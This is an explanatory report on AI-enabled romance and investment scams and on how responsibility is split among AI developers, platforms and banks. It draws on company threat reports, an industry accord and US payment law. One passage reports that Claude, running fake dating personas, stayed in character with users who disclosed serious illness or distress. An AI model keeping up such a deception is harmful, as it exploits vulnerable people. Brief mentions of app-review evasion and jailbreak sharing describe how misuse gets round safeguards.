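# Responsibility for AI-enabled harm when misuse spans several platforms and providers

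## How one scam is divided among an AI provider, a dating service, a messenger and a payment company

Many online frauds use the services of several companies. A scammer may write messages with one company's AI model, reach the victim through an advert or dating app run by another, continue the conversation on a messenger and collect the money through a bank. Responsibility for the harm is hard to assign because each company may know only about its own part, and often only the scammers know the whole scheme.

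Three kinds of company recur in these schemes. An AI developer, or AI provider, makes an AI model and offers it to users or other businesses. They can use the model directly, as with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, or through an API, which lets their own software use it automatically. A contact platform is a service where scammer and victim meet or talk, such as a social network, dating app or messenger. A payment company is a bank, wallet, transfer service or crypto exchange that moves the victim's money.

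### Operation "Date Bait"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that ran across several platforms, which the company's investigators named "Date Bait". The case is documented in some detail, largely because the scammers used ChatGPT for their paperwork. One user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking it for tax advice. The group very likely worked from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. It combined a romance scam, in which the scammer poses as a possible partner and asks for money, with a task scam, in which the victim pays to complete trivial jobs for rewards that do not exist. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

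The scammers first used ChatGPT to write paid social media adverts for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. They targeted men with expensive tastes through keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Each advert linked to an AI chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot offered a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent the man to the messenger Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code.

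On Telegram, some replies came from human workers using ChatGPT and others were generated automatically through the API. The conversation grew more romantic and sexually explicit. The "receptionist" then invited the man to join a fake dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". Both platforms displayed profiles of "available girls" and a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on their bonuses and prizes.

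Once the man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete "tasks" or "missions", each costing more than the last. He might buy a "VIP card", back a chosen woman in a competition or pay a hotel deposit, by bank transfer or from a digital wallet. The scammers called the final and largest demand the "kill" and invented a reason for it, such as a "compensation settlement" or a "verification deposit". When the man had sent as much as he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case closed.

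One letter from the final stage told a victim to pay Rp 20,500,000 to correct a fictitious data-processing error. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, which appears to be off by one decimal place. The rupiah closed at 16,810 to the dollar on 12 February 2026, according to Bank Indonesia's *Performance of Rupiah Stability Indicators (13th February 2026)* (2026), so the demand came to about $1,220. The difference affects what a bank should have noticed, because a customer who suddenly sends $12,000 to a stranger stands out far more than one who sends $1,220.

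The total damage is uncertain. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures because its main evidence was what the scammers themselves had typed. Workers who report to a boss also have some reason to exaggerate. The figures still allow a rough estimate of the typical loss. If the group took in $3,000 a day and defrauded 300 people a month, the average victim lost about $300. Those inputs are only illustrative, but any similar numbers would imply mostly modest payments.

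### What each company could see

OpenAI could see more of the Date Bait scam than an AI developer might expect to. The scammers used ChatGPT to write to victims, connect their software to the API, update the fake dating site, analyse their accounts and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. They also used it to write daily reports, which listed each victim's identity and status, the workers on the case and the estimated "kill" value, the next sum to be taken. In effect, OpenAI's systems held a list of people who were still being defrauded.

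OpenAI's account of the case does not name the social network that carried the adverts. It also mentions no warning to the victims, Telegram or the banks, though someone may still have warned them. OpenAI says in general terms that it works with other companies and with authorities against scams.

Company by company, the case looked roughly like this:

| Company | What it could see | What it could not see | What it could stop |
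|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (AI developer) | Advert texts, chatbot conversations, messages that staff wrote or translated in ChatGPT, internal reports on victims | Who saw the adverts, Telegram messages that never passed through its models, whether any payment arrived | The scammers' ChatGPT accounts and API access |
| The social network that carried the adverts (contact platform) | The advertiser's account, the adverts and their keywords, the users who clicked | The talk on Telegram, the "tasks", the victims' payments | The adverts and the advertiser's account |
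| Telegram (contact platform) | The accounts on both sides, and the messages if they were in ordinary chats | The adverts' targeting, the drafts in ChatGPT, the bank transfers | The scammers' accounts, and with them the conversations |
| "Klub Romantis", "LoveCode" and "SexAction" | Whatever the victim did there | Little that mattered, since the scammers ran them | Nothing: the operators were the scammers |
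| Banks and wallets (payment companies) | Payer, recipient, amount and time, and other payments to the same recipient | The romance, the adverts, the reason for the payment | The transfer, or the account that received it |

OpenAI published nothing about the banks' side, so the last row is an inference from what any transfer contains. The social network's row is based on how online advertising works. Large networks do use the power listed in that row's final column: Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that it removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025. The figure shows that Meta can remove scam adverts in large numbers, but it is weak evidence of success because it comes without a count of the scam adverts that stayed up. OpenAI thought that targeted adverts were a key driver of Date Bait's reach.

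Date Bait was hard for banks to detect because it was an authorised payment scam, a fraud in which the victim is deceived into making the payment personally. A cardholder whose card is stolen can spot the thief's purchase on a statement and dispute it, but here the real customer logs in and wants the money to arrive. If the customer says the payment is a hotel deposit, it looks like one to the bank. Blocking every transfer of this kind would cause many false positives, which are innocent accounts or payments wrongly marked as abusive. The bank that receives the money may have better evidence, because it can notice many unconnected men paying into one new account, but it still cannot read what the scammers told them.

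An investment scam in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) shows how differently the same conversation can look to two companies. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, sent text messages inviting people to WhatsApp groups, where half a dozen accounts discussed investments. One played an expert, and the rest played investors with varying degrees of confidence. On WhatsApp they looked like separate people talking, but in ChatGPT the conversation was a single block of Chinese text, with every part already written, which the scammers had ChatGPT translate all at once. OpenAI's staff could compare the two versions because the scammers had happened to text one of its investigators.

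### The same scam on a genuine dating app

In Date Bait the dating services were part of the fraud, so no honest company stood in that position. Suppose instead that the scammers had placed a false profile on a genuine dating app, met the victim there and then moved him to Telegram as before. The table changes in these rows:

| Company | What changes |
|---|---|
| Social network | It drops out. There is no advert to remove and no advertiser to ban. |
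| Genuine dating app | It takes the place of the fake sites at the first meeting. It can see the false profile, the device and connection behind it, everyone the profile has matched with, and the messages until the pair leave. It cannot see Telegram or the payments. It can remove the profile and warn the people who matched with it. |
| OpenAI | It sees requests for a dating profile and some opening lines, which honest users also ask for, in place of adverts for an escort club. |
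| Telegram | It sees much the same conversation, but the victim arrives through a private invitation. The tracking link and promo code, which tied every victim to one campaign, are gone. |
| Banks and wallets | Nothing changes. |

The important advantage here is that an independent company, the dating app, holds the scammer's account and can contact the victim from the very start. Other users may also report the profile. But the app can't see the conversation once it moves to a messenger, and a suggestion to move is weak evidence of fraud because honest couples often do the same. The app could delete a false profile the next morning without the victim finding out, because by then he is talking to the same person on Telegram. Whether removing the profile protects him depends on whether the app also tells users who had already been in contact with it.

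Where the victim first meets the scammer also affects the argument about fault. A social network that accepted payment for a scam advert has a harder time presenting itself as a bystander than a dating app that gave a scammer a free account, though the victim may have lost the same $300 in either case.

### What encryption hides from a messenger

A messenger company can read the conversations it carries unless they are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the participants can read them. Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted. Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* explains that these "cloud chats" have client-server encryption, which protects a message on its way between the user's device and Telegram's servers. End-to-end encryption applies to voice and video calls and to a separate type of conversation called a Secret Chat.

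According to Telegram's privacy policy, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, the company stores messages, photos, videos and documents from cloud chats on its servers. It encrypts them and holds the keys in data centres in other jurisdictions, so that a burglar or a local engineer cannot open them. Telegram itself can still read the messages because it controls both the data and the keys. OpenAI did not state which type of chat the Date Bait scammers used. If they used ordinary cloud chats, encryption did not prevent Telegram from examining the messages, though it would still have had to pick out the fraudulent ones among billions.

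Telegram may hold useful information even about a Secret Chat. Another clause of its policy, also on ConductAtlas, allows it to collect a user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), devices and past usernames, and to keep them for up to 12 months. *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024) reports that since September 2024, Telegram may disclose a criminal suspect's IP address and phone number to the authorities after a valid judicial order. This disclosure does not warn the victim's bank that a payment is about to leave.

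WhatsApp, which does use end-to-end encryption, is a better test of what a messenger can do without reading messages. According to WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019), the company looked for abusive accounts at registration, during messaging and after user reports. It was then removing over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour, more than 75% of them without a recent user report. WhatsApp also saw the text of some conversations. ProPublica's 2021 investigation, *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users*, described more than 1,000 contract workers who reviewed messages that users had flagged and WhatsApp's software had forwarded to the company. This doesn't break the encryption, because someone in the conversation has chosen to share the messages.

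User reports matter beyond WhatsApp. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn surveyed online services with billions of users in total and found that more of them relied on reporting features than on any other way of detecting abuse. But the reporting tools did not consistently cover the kinds of abuse users might encounter.

These methods can miss a romance scam. Software that looks for bulk behaviour may catch an account that sends the same invitation to thousands of phones, but a scammer posing as a mentor in a long exchange with one man behaves much like a real girlfriend or a talkative friend. The man could report the conversation, but he will not while he believes in it, and by the time he stops believing he has usually paid. End-to-end encryption therefore hinders a messenger's detection most while the scammer is persuading the victim, and much less at the start,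 when new accounts are contacting strangers in large numbers.

### A fake dating network with several AI developers

A case from later in 2026 had the opposite pattern from Date Bait. The AI developer's model produced most of the conversation, but the developer could see little of the fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used the company's Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

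Users, typically in the United States, swiped through profiles, about three in four of which were Claude personas. The rest belonged to real gig workers, who did what Claude could not, such as joining live video calls or following users back on social media. Each message used up part of an allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins. The scheme took their money a little at a time rather than through a single ruinous demand, as in Date Bait.

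The studio used models from different AI developers for different jobs. Claude ran the personas. A small model from another company suggested replies for the gig workers to tap, rated the attractiveness of faces and screened photos and voice recordings, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's written reasoning touched on the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

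The scheme also involved app stores and resellers of AI access. The studio disguised its apps from Apple and Google with a component that switched on only during app store review, and it varied the code from app to app so that the stores' similarity checks would not link them. The apps could also send users to outside payment processors through a built-in browser, a feature the studio could hide from reviewers. The studio obtained and rotated its access to AI models through resellers in China, so the account that Anthropic saw may not have belonged to the people running the apps.

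Anthropic banned the accounts, sent details of the evasion to Apple and Google and passed findings to the other AI developers. It published no estimate of what users lost. The contrast with Date Bait suggests that how much an AI developer knows about a scam depends heavily on how the scammer uses the model. The developer can learn a great deal from staff who type their worries and victim lists into a chatbot, but very little from an automated connection that carries only flirtation.

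Scammers no longer have to build their own software to run a scam across several platforms. In *Deceptive by Design* (2026), Michael Di Girolamo of C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates conflict and security issues, examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One program, SCRM Champion, let its user run conversations on 15 platforms from one screen, with AI-generated replies, and pass a target from one worker to another. A related program for monitoring staff, CloudSeven, had code for more than 20 AI models and model providers, which would let a customer who lost access to one switch to another. The code shows what the software could do, not how often scammers did it, and the vendors presented their products as tools for Chinese firms selling abroad. With this design, the scammer can see the whole conversation on one dashboard, while each platform and AI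 developer has only part of it.

### Fragments, excuses and an absent culprit

Every company in Date Bait has a defence that is partly true. OpenAI can answer that a text about a romantic club harms nobody until someone publishes it. The social network can answer that the fraud took place on Telegram, and Telegram can answer that the victim came from an advert and lost his money at a bank. The bank can answer that its customer ordered the payment. Each company could have interrupted the scheme, but each can name another that was better placed to do so. Di Girolamo notes that jurisdictions such as the United States and the United Kingdom pursue AI-enabled crime through ordinary fraud and cybercrime law, which deals with the criminal act and leaves liability for the enabling tools unclear.

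The scammers are the obvious people to hold responsible, but victims can seldom reach them. In Date Bait, they were probably in a different country from the men they robbed. In the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, many of the people writing the messages are themselves victims of human trafficking, so arresting them may miss whoever profited. OpenAI also observed that scam centres very often respond to a ban by starting again with some details changed. After WhatsApp removed the investment groups in the 2025 case, the scammers drafted messages to their targets blaming the removal on a competitor's false report.

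Companies could connect the parts of a scam that each of them sees by sharing signals, which are pieces of information that help another company find the same abuse on its own service. Date Bait produced many, including the Telegram usernames, the tracking link, the addresses of the fake sites and the accounts that received the money. Signal sharing means passing such information between companies under agreed rules, and a group of companies that pool information about suspected fraud is a fraud consortium. A signal may point to an innocent person, who then loses an account at several companies at once and may sue. Legislators sometimes address that risk with a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it acts in a stated way.

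The problem therefore raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is who should bear a loss that the scammer will not repay, and the second is what a company must do with the partial evidence it holds while the fraud is still going on. A rule that made banks refund every Date Bait victim would settle who bears those men's losses, but not whether OpenAI had to tell anyone when it held a list of victims and the next demand to be made of each.

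## The view that AI developers should detect misuse, ban accounts and share findings voluntarily

The largest AI developers mostly want each company to decide for itself what to do with partial evidence of a scam. On this view, an AI developer should look for scammers among its users, ban those it finds and tell other companies and the police whatever would help them. The law should protect companies that do this in good faith. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work roughly this way. They don't rule out every legal duty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong, accepts mandatory reports of serious AI incidents if the law defines them precisely (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

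### Organised crime, speed and the fear of liability

Much of the argument rests on the role of organized crime in fraud. In the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and eight other companies say the most damaging scammers often work for transnational criminal syndicates. They put consumers' losses at an estimated $442 billion in a year. Because the syndicates exploit many legitimate services at once, the signatories want every industry involved to respond, along with governments, which can make arrests.

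In 2026, OpenAI disrupted a scam network that was probably based in or around Poipet, Cambodia, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams at the same time, and its members also posed as police and demanded invented fines. Some users kept records of workers' debts and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Banning such an organisation's ChatGPT accounts removes one of its tools but doesn't reach its owners, and OpenAI concluded that effective action has to target the groups that profit.

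OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also argues that AI developers are well placed to help because scammers reveal themselves when they use AI. It gives the example of fraudulent job applicants with suspected links to North Korea, who had probably built AI into every step of their scheme. This let OpenAI share findings about each stage with other companies and the authorities.

The companies also want room to act quickly, because signals can soon go out of date as scam centres adapt to bans. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a legal deadline can do harm if it is set as though a company already knows the cause and full effect of an incident. The company may then file an unreliable report or struggle to finish its analysis in time.

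The other main argument against compulsion is that companies will share less if they fear liability. The Forum holds that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value if companies expect it to lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It argues that members of a sharing group would "rationally limit what they share" if joining exposed them to reporting requirements. It also expects very broad reporting duties to discourage voluntary early warnings.

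The Forum's claim that fear of liability discourages sharing is plausible, but the Forum represents the companies that would bear the duties, and it doesn't measure how much sharing this fear has prevented. Liability can also encourage sharing. A company has a reason to keep quiet if it fears a lawsuit from an innocent customer it reported to a bank, but it has a reason to speak up if it fears a lawsuit from a victim it could have warned. The Forum's argument is therefore stronger against penalties for sharing than against penalties for doing nothing.

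### What AI developers do when they find a scam

OpenAI has a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers who look for malicious use of its models, and Anthropic has a similar Threat Intelligence team. When they find a scam, they ban the accounts they can link to it and use what they learned to improve detection. They may then publish a threat report, or pass signals (usually called "indicators" in these reports) to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic says it shares intelligence "where appropriate", a judgment it makes itself.

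Anthropic's disruption of a network of fake dating apps in 2026 shows how a developer can divide its findings among recipients. Anthropic published web domains, a network address and two app package names that it believed the studio behind the apps controlled, so anyone could search for them. It kept the studio's app store identities for Apple and Google, which could readily act on them. It named no payment company among the recipients of its findings.

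A published report can also help companies that its publisher never contacted. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI thanked Anthropic for reporting that allowed it to connect two influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The people behind an operation on Anthropic's service had also run one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A scam group that moved from one AI developer to another might be traced in a similar way.

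### OpenAI and WhatsApp against the same scammers

In 2025, OpenAI and Meta acted against the same scam centre in Cambodia. OpenAI called the scheme "Wrong Number" because the scammers had texted one of its investigators. They texted apparently random British mobile numbers, offering more than $5 for each TikTok "like". OpenAI found that some sellers of social media likes charge less than $10 for a thousand.

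Anyone who replied was soon talking to the scammers on WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The scammers told recruits how much they had supposedly earned and sometimes paid them a small sum to build trust. Then they asked for an opening deposit, which could reach several hundred dollars, though one message asked for only £20 in cryptocurrency.

ChatGPT had written the first text message and translated many of the later conversations, in languages from Spanish to Kinyarwanda. The routine greetings on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI could therefore see the offer and much of the persuasion, but probably not every step between them. The first text contained a link to a WhatsApp chat, a kind of signal that a messaging service can use.

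OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts. That August, Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) credited WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI with disrupting the centre's scams. Neither Meta nor OpenAI published what it had given the other. In October, OpenAI wrote that it and Meta had each shared information about scammers and that this had contributed to further investigation and enforcement, but it did not name the case or specify the kind of data.

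The effect of the joint action is therefore difficult to measure. Meta also announced that WhatsApp had banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but it gave no separate figure for the joint action. Neither Meta nor OpenAI mentioned warning Telegram, TikTok or the crypto services in the chain. Some recruits had apparently paid, since OpenAI saw them demanding refunds, but neither company reported contacting victims or recovering money.

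The Poipet case is better evidence that sharing can change what an AI developer does, because OpenAI opened its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, though it might eventually have found the network without help. OpenAI banned the accounts, made it harder for the scammers to return and sent further signals to industry partners and the authorities. The scammers' messages suggested hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. It did not name the partners or report what they did with its signals.

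### What the Industry Accord promises

Google and ten other companies signed the Accord on 16 March 2026, at a United Nations fraud summit in Vienna. Courington (2026), in *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*, lists the others as Adobe, Amazon, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. Anthropic did not sign. Match Group owns the dating app Tinder, so the Accord covers some of the places where romance scams begin.

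The signatories adopted four goals, only one of which deals mainly with sharing:

| Goal | Main promises | Promises on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Detect scams "where actionable signals are present", prohibit them in terms of use, promote proportionate identity checks | None |
| Cooperation and collective learning | Share knowledge and work with police | Share best practices and "other information" about scams "as permitted by applicable law"; "explore pathways" to share the best methods; give police and trusted government partners a way to report scams |
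| Resilience | Respond swiftly and proportionately, protect privacy and free expression | Work with governments and civil society on defensive tools |
| Public awareness | Teach people to recognise scams, give users a clear way to report them | None between companies |

The phrase "other information" could include a scammer's username or bank account. But the signatories do not promise to send another company a signal about a scam that is still running, so a company could "explore pathways" for years without sharing anything. The police channel carries reports from the authorities to the companies, and the companies make no matching promise to report what they find.

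The legal qualifier is easier to defend, since no company can promise to break privacy law. But it leaves each company's lawyers to decide how much the law allows, and a cautious lawyer may allow very little. The signatories also agreed to act in line with their own policies and practices. The Accord sets no deadlines, measures of success or penalties, and it appoints no one to check whether the signatories have kept their promises.

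The Accord names the Global Signal Exchange, a platform where companies can pass on scam signals, and Courington promised that Google would share more through it in 2026. Google also plans guides on sharing data and referring cases to the police. These promises are more specific than most of the Accord, so outsiders could at least ask Google later whether it had kept them.

The Accord also names the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that brings together governments, police, telecoms providers and technology companies. OpenAI had joined it in December 2025 as a "Foundation Member", and the alliance announced that OpenAI would contribute to its research, advisory board and work across industries. Membership gives OpenAI a regular way to meet the telecoms companies missing from the Accord, but the announcement included no commitment to pass on signals from ChatGPT.

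No bank, crypto exchange, telecoms company or stand-alone payment company signed the Accord, and neither did Telegram. In a scheme like Date Bait, the agreement would cover OpenAI but not the messaging service or the banks. The signatories want payment services to require stricter authorisation checks than communication services do. Some signatories run their own payment services, but much of the extra work would fall on companies that did not sign.

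The signatories also ask governments for a "Good Samaritan" safe harbour, which would protect a company from "undue" civil or criminal liability and from regulatory penalties when it acts in good faith to prevent or disrupt scams. This protection is easiest to justify for a company that reports a suspicious account to a bank and turns out to be wrong.

The Accord does not define "undue", so a broad version of the protection could also cover a company's failure to share what it knows. Suppose an AI developer bans a scammer but tells nobody about the victims it has identified. The company might claim protection from liability to those victims as well, because the ban was a good-faith attempt to disrupt the scam. A narrower rule could protect sharing a signal without excusing the decision not to share one. The signatories ask for protection without offering a minimum standard of conduct in exchange.

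### Why the Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly excludes fraud

AI developers also have a more formal agreement to share information with one another, but they designed it for different dangers. By March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed the voluntary agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it is meant to manage major risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

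The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members may share: weaknesses in AI models, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The document does not mention fraud or scams.

Some information about fraud might still qualify. If a scammer found a new way to make a model ignore its safeguards, members could share the method as a weakness. The agreement might also cover the resellers who supplied the fake dating apps with access to Claude, because they bypassed Anthropic's access controls. But a scammer who opens an ordinary account and asks for a flirtatious message in Indonesian has neither broken into the model nor revealed a dangerous capability. Most of what OpenAI learned about Date Bait would probably fall outside the agreement.

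The Frontier Model Forum calls the scope of its information-sharing agreement "deliberately narrow" and argues that this helps the right specialists exchange useful information. Members may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats or testing models, which protects companies from rivals exploiting their disclosures for commercial gain. The agreement's membership also limits how much it can help scam victims. Even if it covered fraud, AI developers would be warning each other and not the victim's bank.

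In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The Forum planned to invite other AI developers to take part. It did not publish how many items members had shared or how often they had acted on them.

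### The difficulty of checking what companies share

The main objection to the voluntary system is that outsiders cannot tell how well it works. If OpenAI says publicly that it sent signals to "industry partners", a victim cannot find out whether those partners included the bank that was about to send the victim's money. A company could publish the same statement whether it had shared every useful signal or only one.

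Threat reports do not show how much misuse occurs, because the companies choose the cases. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. Its analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity covered only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. That is a sensible way to study attackers' methods, but not to estimate the total amount of misuse.

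The subjects vary too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two Chinese campaigns. One criticised the building of AI data centres in America, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covered two more influence operations. OpenAI published the Poipet fraud case between these two reports, so it was still reporting on scams. Even so, a reader cannot tell whether a report without a fraud case reflects fewer scams, fewer investigations or a decision to write about something else.

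The reports are more than advertising, though. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had stayed in character with dating-app users who were seriously ill or in distress, which reflected badly on the company. A company that feared legal penalties for such failures might have left that out, which is probably the best argument for keeping publication voluntary.

The companies also have a good reason to keep some details secret, because scammers can read threat reports and learn to avoid the clues that exposed other networks. OpenAI found scammers telling ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its writing, possibly because people online had been discussing them as a sign of AI-written text. The Forum adds that confidential exchange protects members' intellectual property and helps them comply with competition law.

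These reasons justify keeping particular clues and suspects secret, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold totals. An AI developer could publish how many scam networks it found in a year, how many signals it sent to messaging apps and payment companies, and how many recipients acted on them. A scammer would learn almost nothing from those numbers. Meta already publishes the number of WhatsApp accounts it bans for links to scam centres.

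## The view that banks or contact platforms should bear the victim's loss

Even if AI developers passed on every signal they had, some scams would succeed, and someone would have to bear the loss. Consumer advocates in the United States want the payment company to repay the victim. Banks and other payment firms want contact platforms to pay at least part of the loss, because so many scams begin on them. Critics of both proposals, including the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object to making any company pay if it has done nothing wrong. For now, US law leaves most of these losses with the victim.

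### How US law separates stolen payments from deceived ones

The main statute is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through rules called Regulation E. It protects consumers from "unauthorised" transfers. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that these are transfers that someone else starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. A customer who reports the theft promptly loses at most $50, and one who reports it late usually loses at most $500. The bank bears the rest, even if it did nothing wrong.

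Customers who send the money themselves do not have this protection. Thoelcke (2026), in *Banks Say You Authorized It*, describes a caller who poses as the bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move $10,000 into a "safe" account. The bank treats the payment as authorised, and the customer loses all of it. If the caller had stolen the customer's password and moved the money himself, a customer who reported it promptly would have lost at most $50.

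Between these two cases is the customer who is tricked into handing over a password or security code. Under the regulator's official interpretation, described in National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*, a transfer still counts as unauthorised if the scammer obtained the means of access by fraud. *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, a Cato article by Singleton (2026), discusses a recent case that raises the question of whether a bank that is not at fault must cover such a loss. Under the official interpretation, it generally must. According to the complaint data Thoelcke cites, however, banks have refused such claims on the ground that the customer supplied a PIN or a text code.

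One scam can involve both kinds of payment. Orrick's *District court narrows consumer's fraud claims against credit union* (2026) describes a case in which a scammer persuaded a woman in Maine to install remote access software, then moved money between her own accounts. In January 2026, a federal court dismissed part of her suit against the credit union and let the rest proceed.

Courts have usually applied a different law, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, to wire transfers. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that liability under Article 4A depends on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. In a suit against Citibank, New York's attorney general is trying to bring part of the online wire process under the 1978 Act. The state argues that the Act covers the electronic debit from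 the customer's account, but not the separate transfer between banks. Citibank says that both are parts of a single wire transfer.

A federal district court accepted the state's reasoning at an early stage, but Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* reports that another court dismissed a claim over a $110,000 wire induced by a scam. The Citibank appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). A win for New York would help customers whose accounts scammers had broken into, but it would not by itself help people like the men in Date Bait, who made the payments themselves.

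Victims who sent the money themselves have mostly lost claims under the Act. Baker Sterchi Cowden & Rice's *Fraud Fallout* describes *Cook v. USAA*, in which a court dismissed the claim because the deceived customer had authorised the transfers. Claims under other laws may also fail, even when the losses are large and there were warning signs. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Citibank of ignoring red flags while scammers took nearly $4 million from a Texas man's family trusts. The scam began as a romance on social media.

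State courts have been more open to some claims. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer who lost $390,000 to a scam involving a fake antivirus bill and gold coins. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge allowed the case to go forward. Another New York judge refused to dismiss the state's lawsuit against the operator of Zelle, an instant payment service, over more than $1 billion in alleged scams (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). Neither ruling decides who will ultimately bear the losses.

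### Why consumer advocates want payment companies to repay

Consumer advocates want Congress to remove the distinction between payments made by a thief and payments a victim is tricked into making. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) asks lawmakers to protect consumers from liability when someone defrauds them into starting a transfer. Rust (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, points out that a bank that refunds such a payment today does so voluntarily.

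The argument for making the payment company bear the loss is partly practical. The scammer may use any of several AI models, adverts and messengers, but the money has to move from one account to another, so the payment is the last point at which a company can prevent the loss. A payment company can also spread the cost of refunds over millions of customers, while a single victim may lose their life savings.

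In testimony to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2025) favoured splitting liability between the institution that sends the money and the one that receives it, so that both have a reason to protect consumers. This would matter in a case like Date Bait, where the receiving bank was probably better placed to notice the fraud.

Banks reply that they would have to restrict payments for everyone. The American Bankers Association warned the appeal court in the Citibank case that wider liability could bring strict limits, higher fees or an end to online wires, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025). The association has an interest in the outcome, but its warning is plausible, because a bank that must refund every scam will hold up more payments, including some genuine ones.

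In July 2026, the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined to make banks bear losses from scams in which the victim authorised the payment (Pape, 2026, *GOP fraud plan*). It instead backed giving banks more time before they must release deposited money.

### Why payment firms want contact platforms to pay

British payment firms, which must already refund many scam victims, have made the fullest case for making platforms pay. *The new origin of APP fraud*, written for their trade body, the Payments Association, reports that 66% of British authorised payment scams (known there as authorised push payment, or APP, fraud) in the first half of 2025 began online and another 17% through telecoms. The association complains that payment firms pay refunds while the platforms where victims meet scammers have no equivalent duty. It wants enforceable standards for platforms,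 with penalties for systemic failures.

The figures support charging platforms less strongly than they first appear to. British victims said the fraud began on a Meta service in 54% of cases in 2023, but those cases made up only 18% of the £341 million lost, or about £61 million. The average loss in a case that began on Meta was less than a fifth of the average elsewhere. Many were probably purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive. A rule that divided losses by number of cases would charge Meta three times as much as one that divided them by value. The data also come largely from what victims told their banks, which often cannot check the advert or the first conversation.

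Platforms are more directly connected to the harm than banks because they can earn money from scams. In an article for The Point, Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University and the economist Joseph Stiglitz cite a Reuters finding that Meta showed more than 15 billion "high risk" adverts a day and earned over $7 billion a year from them. They add that Meta charged suspected scam advertisers more than other advertisers. A bank that sends a scam payment may earn a small fee or nothing. But some platforms, such as free dating apps and messengers, may also earn nothing from a particular scam.

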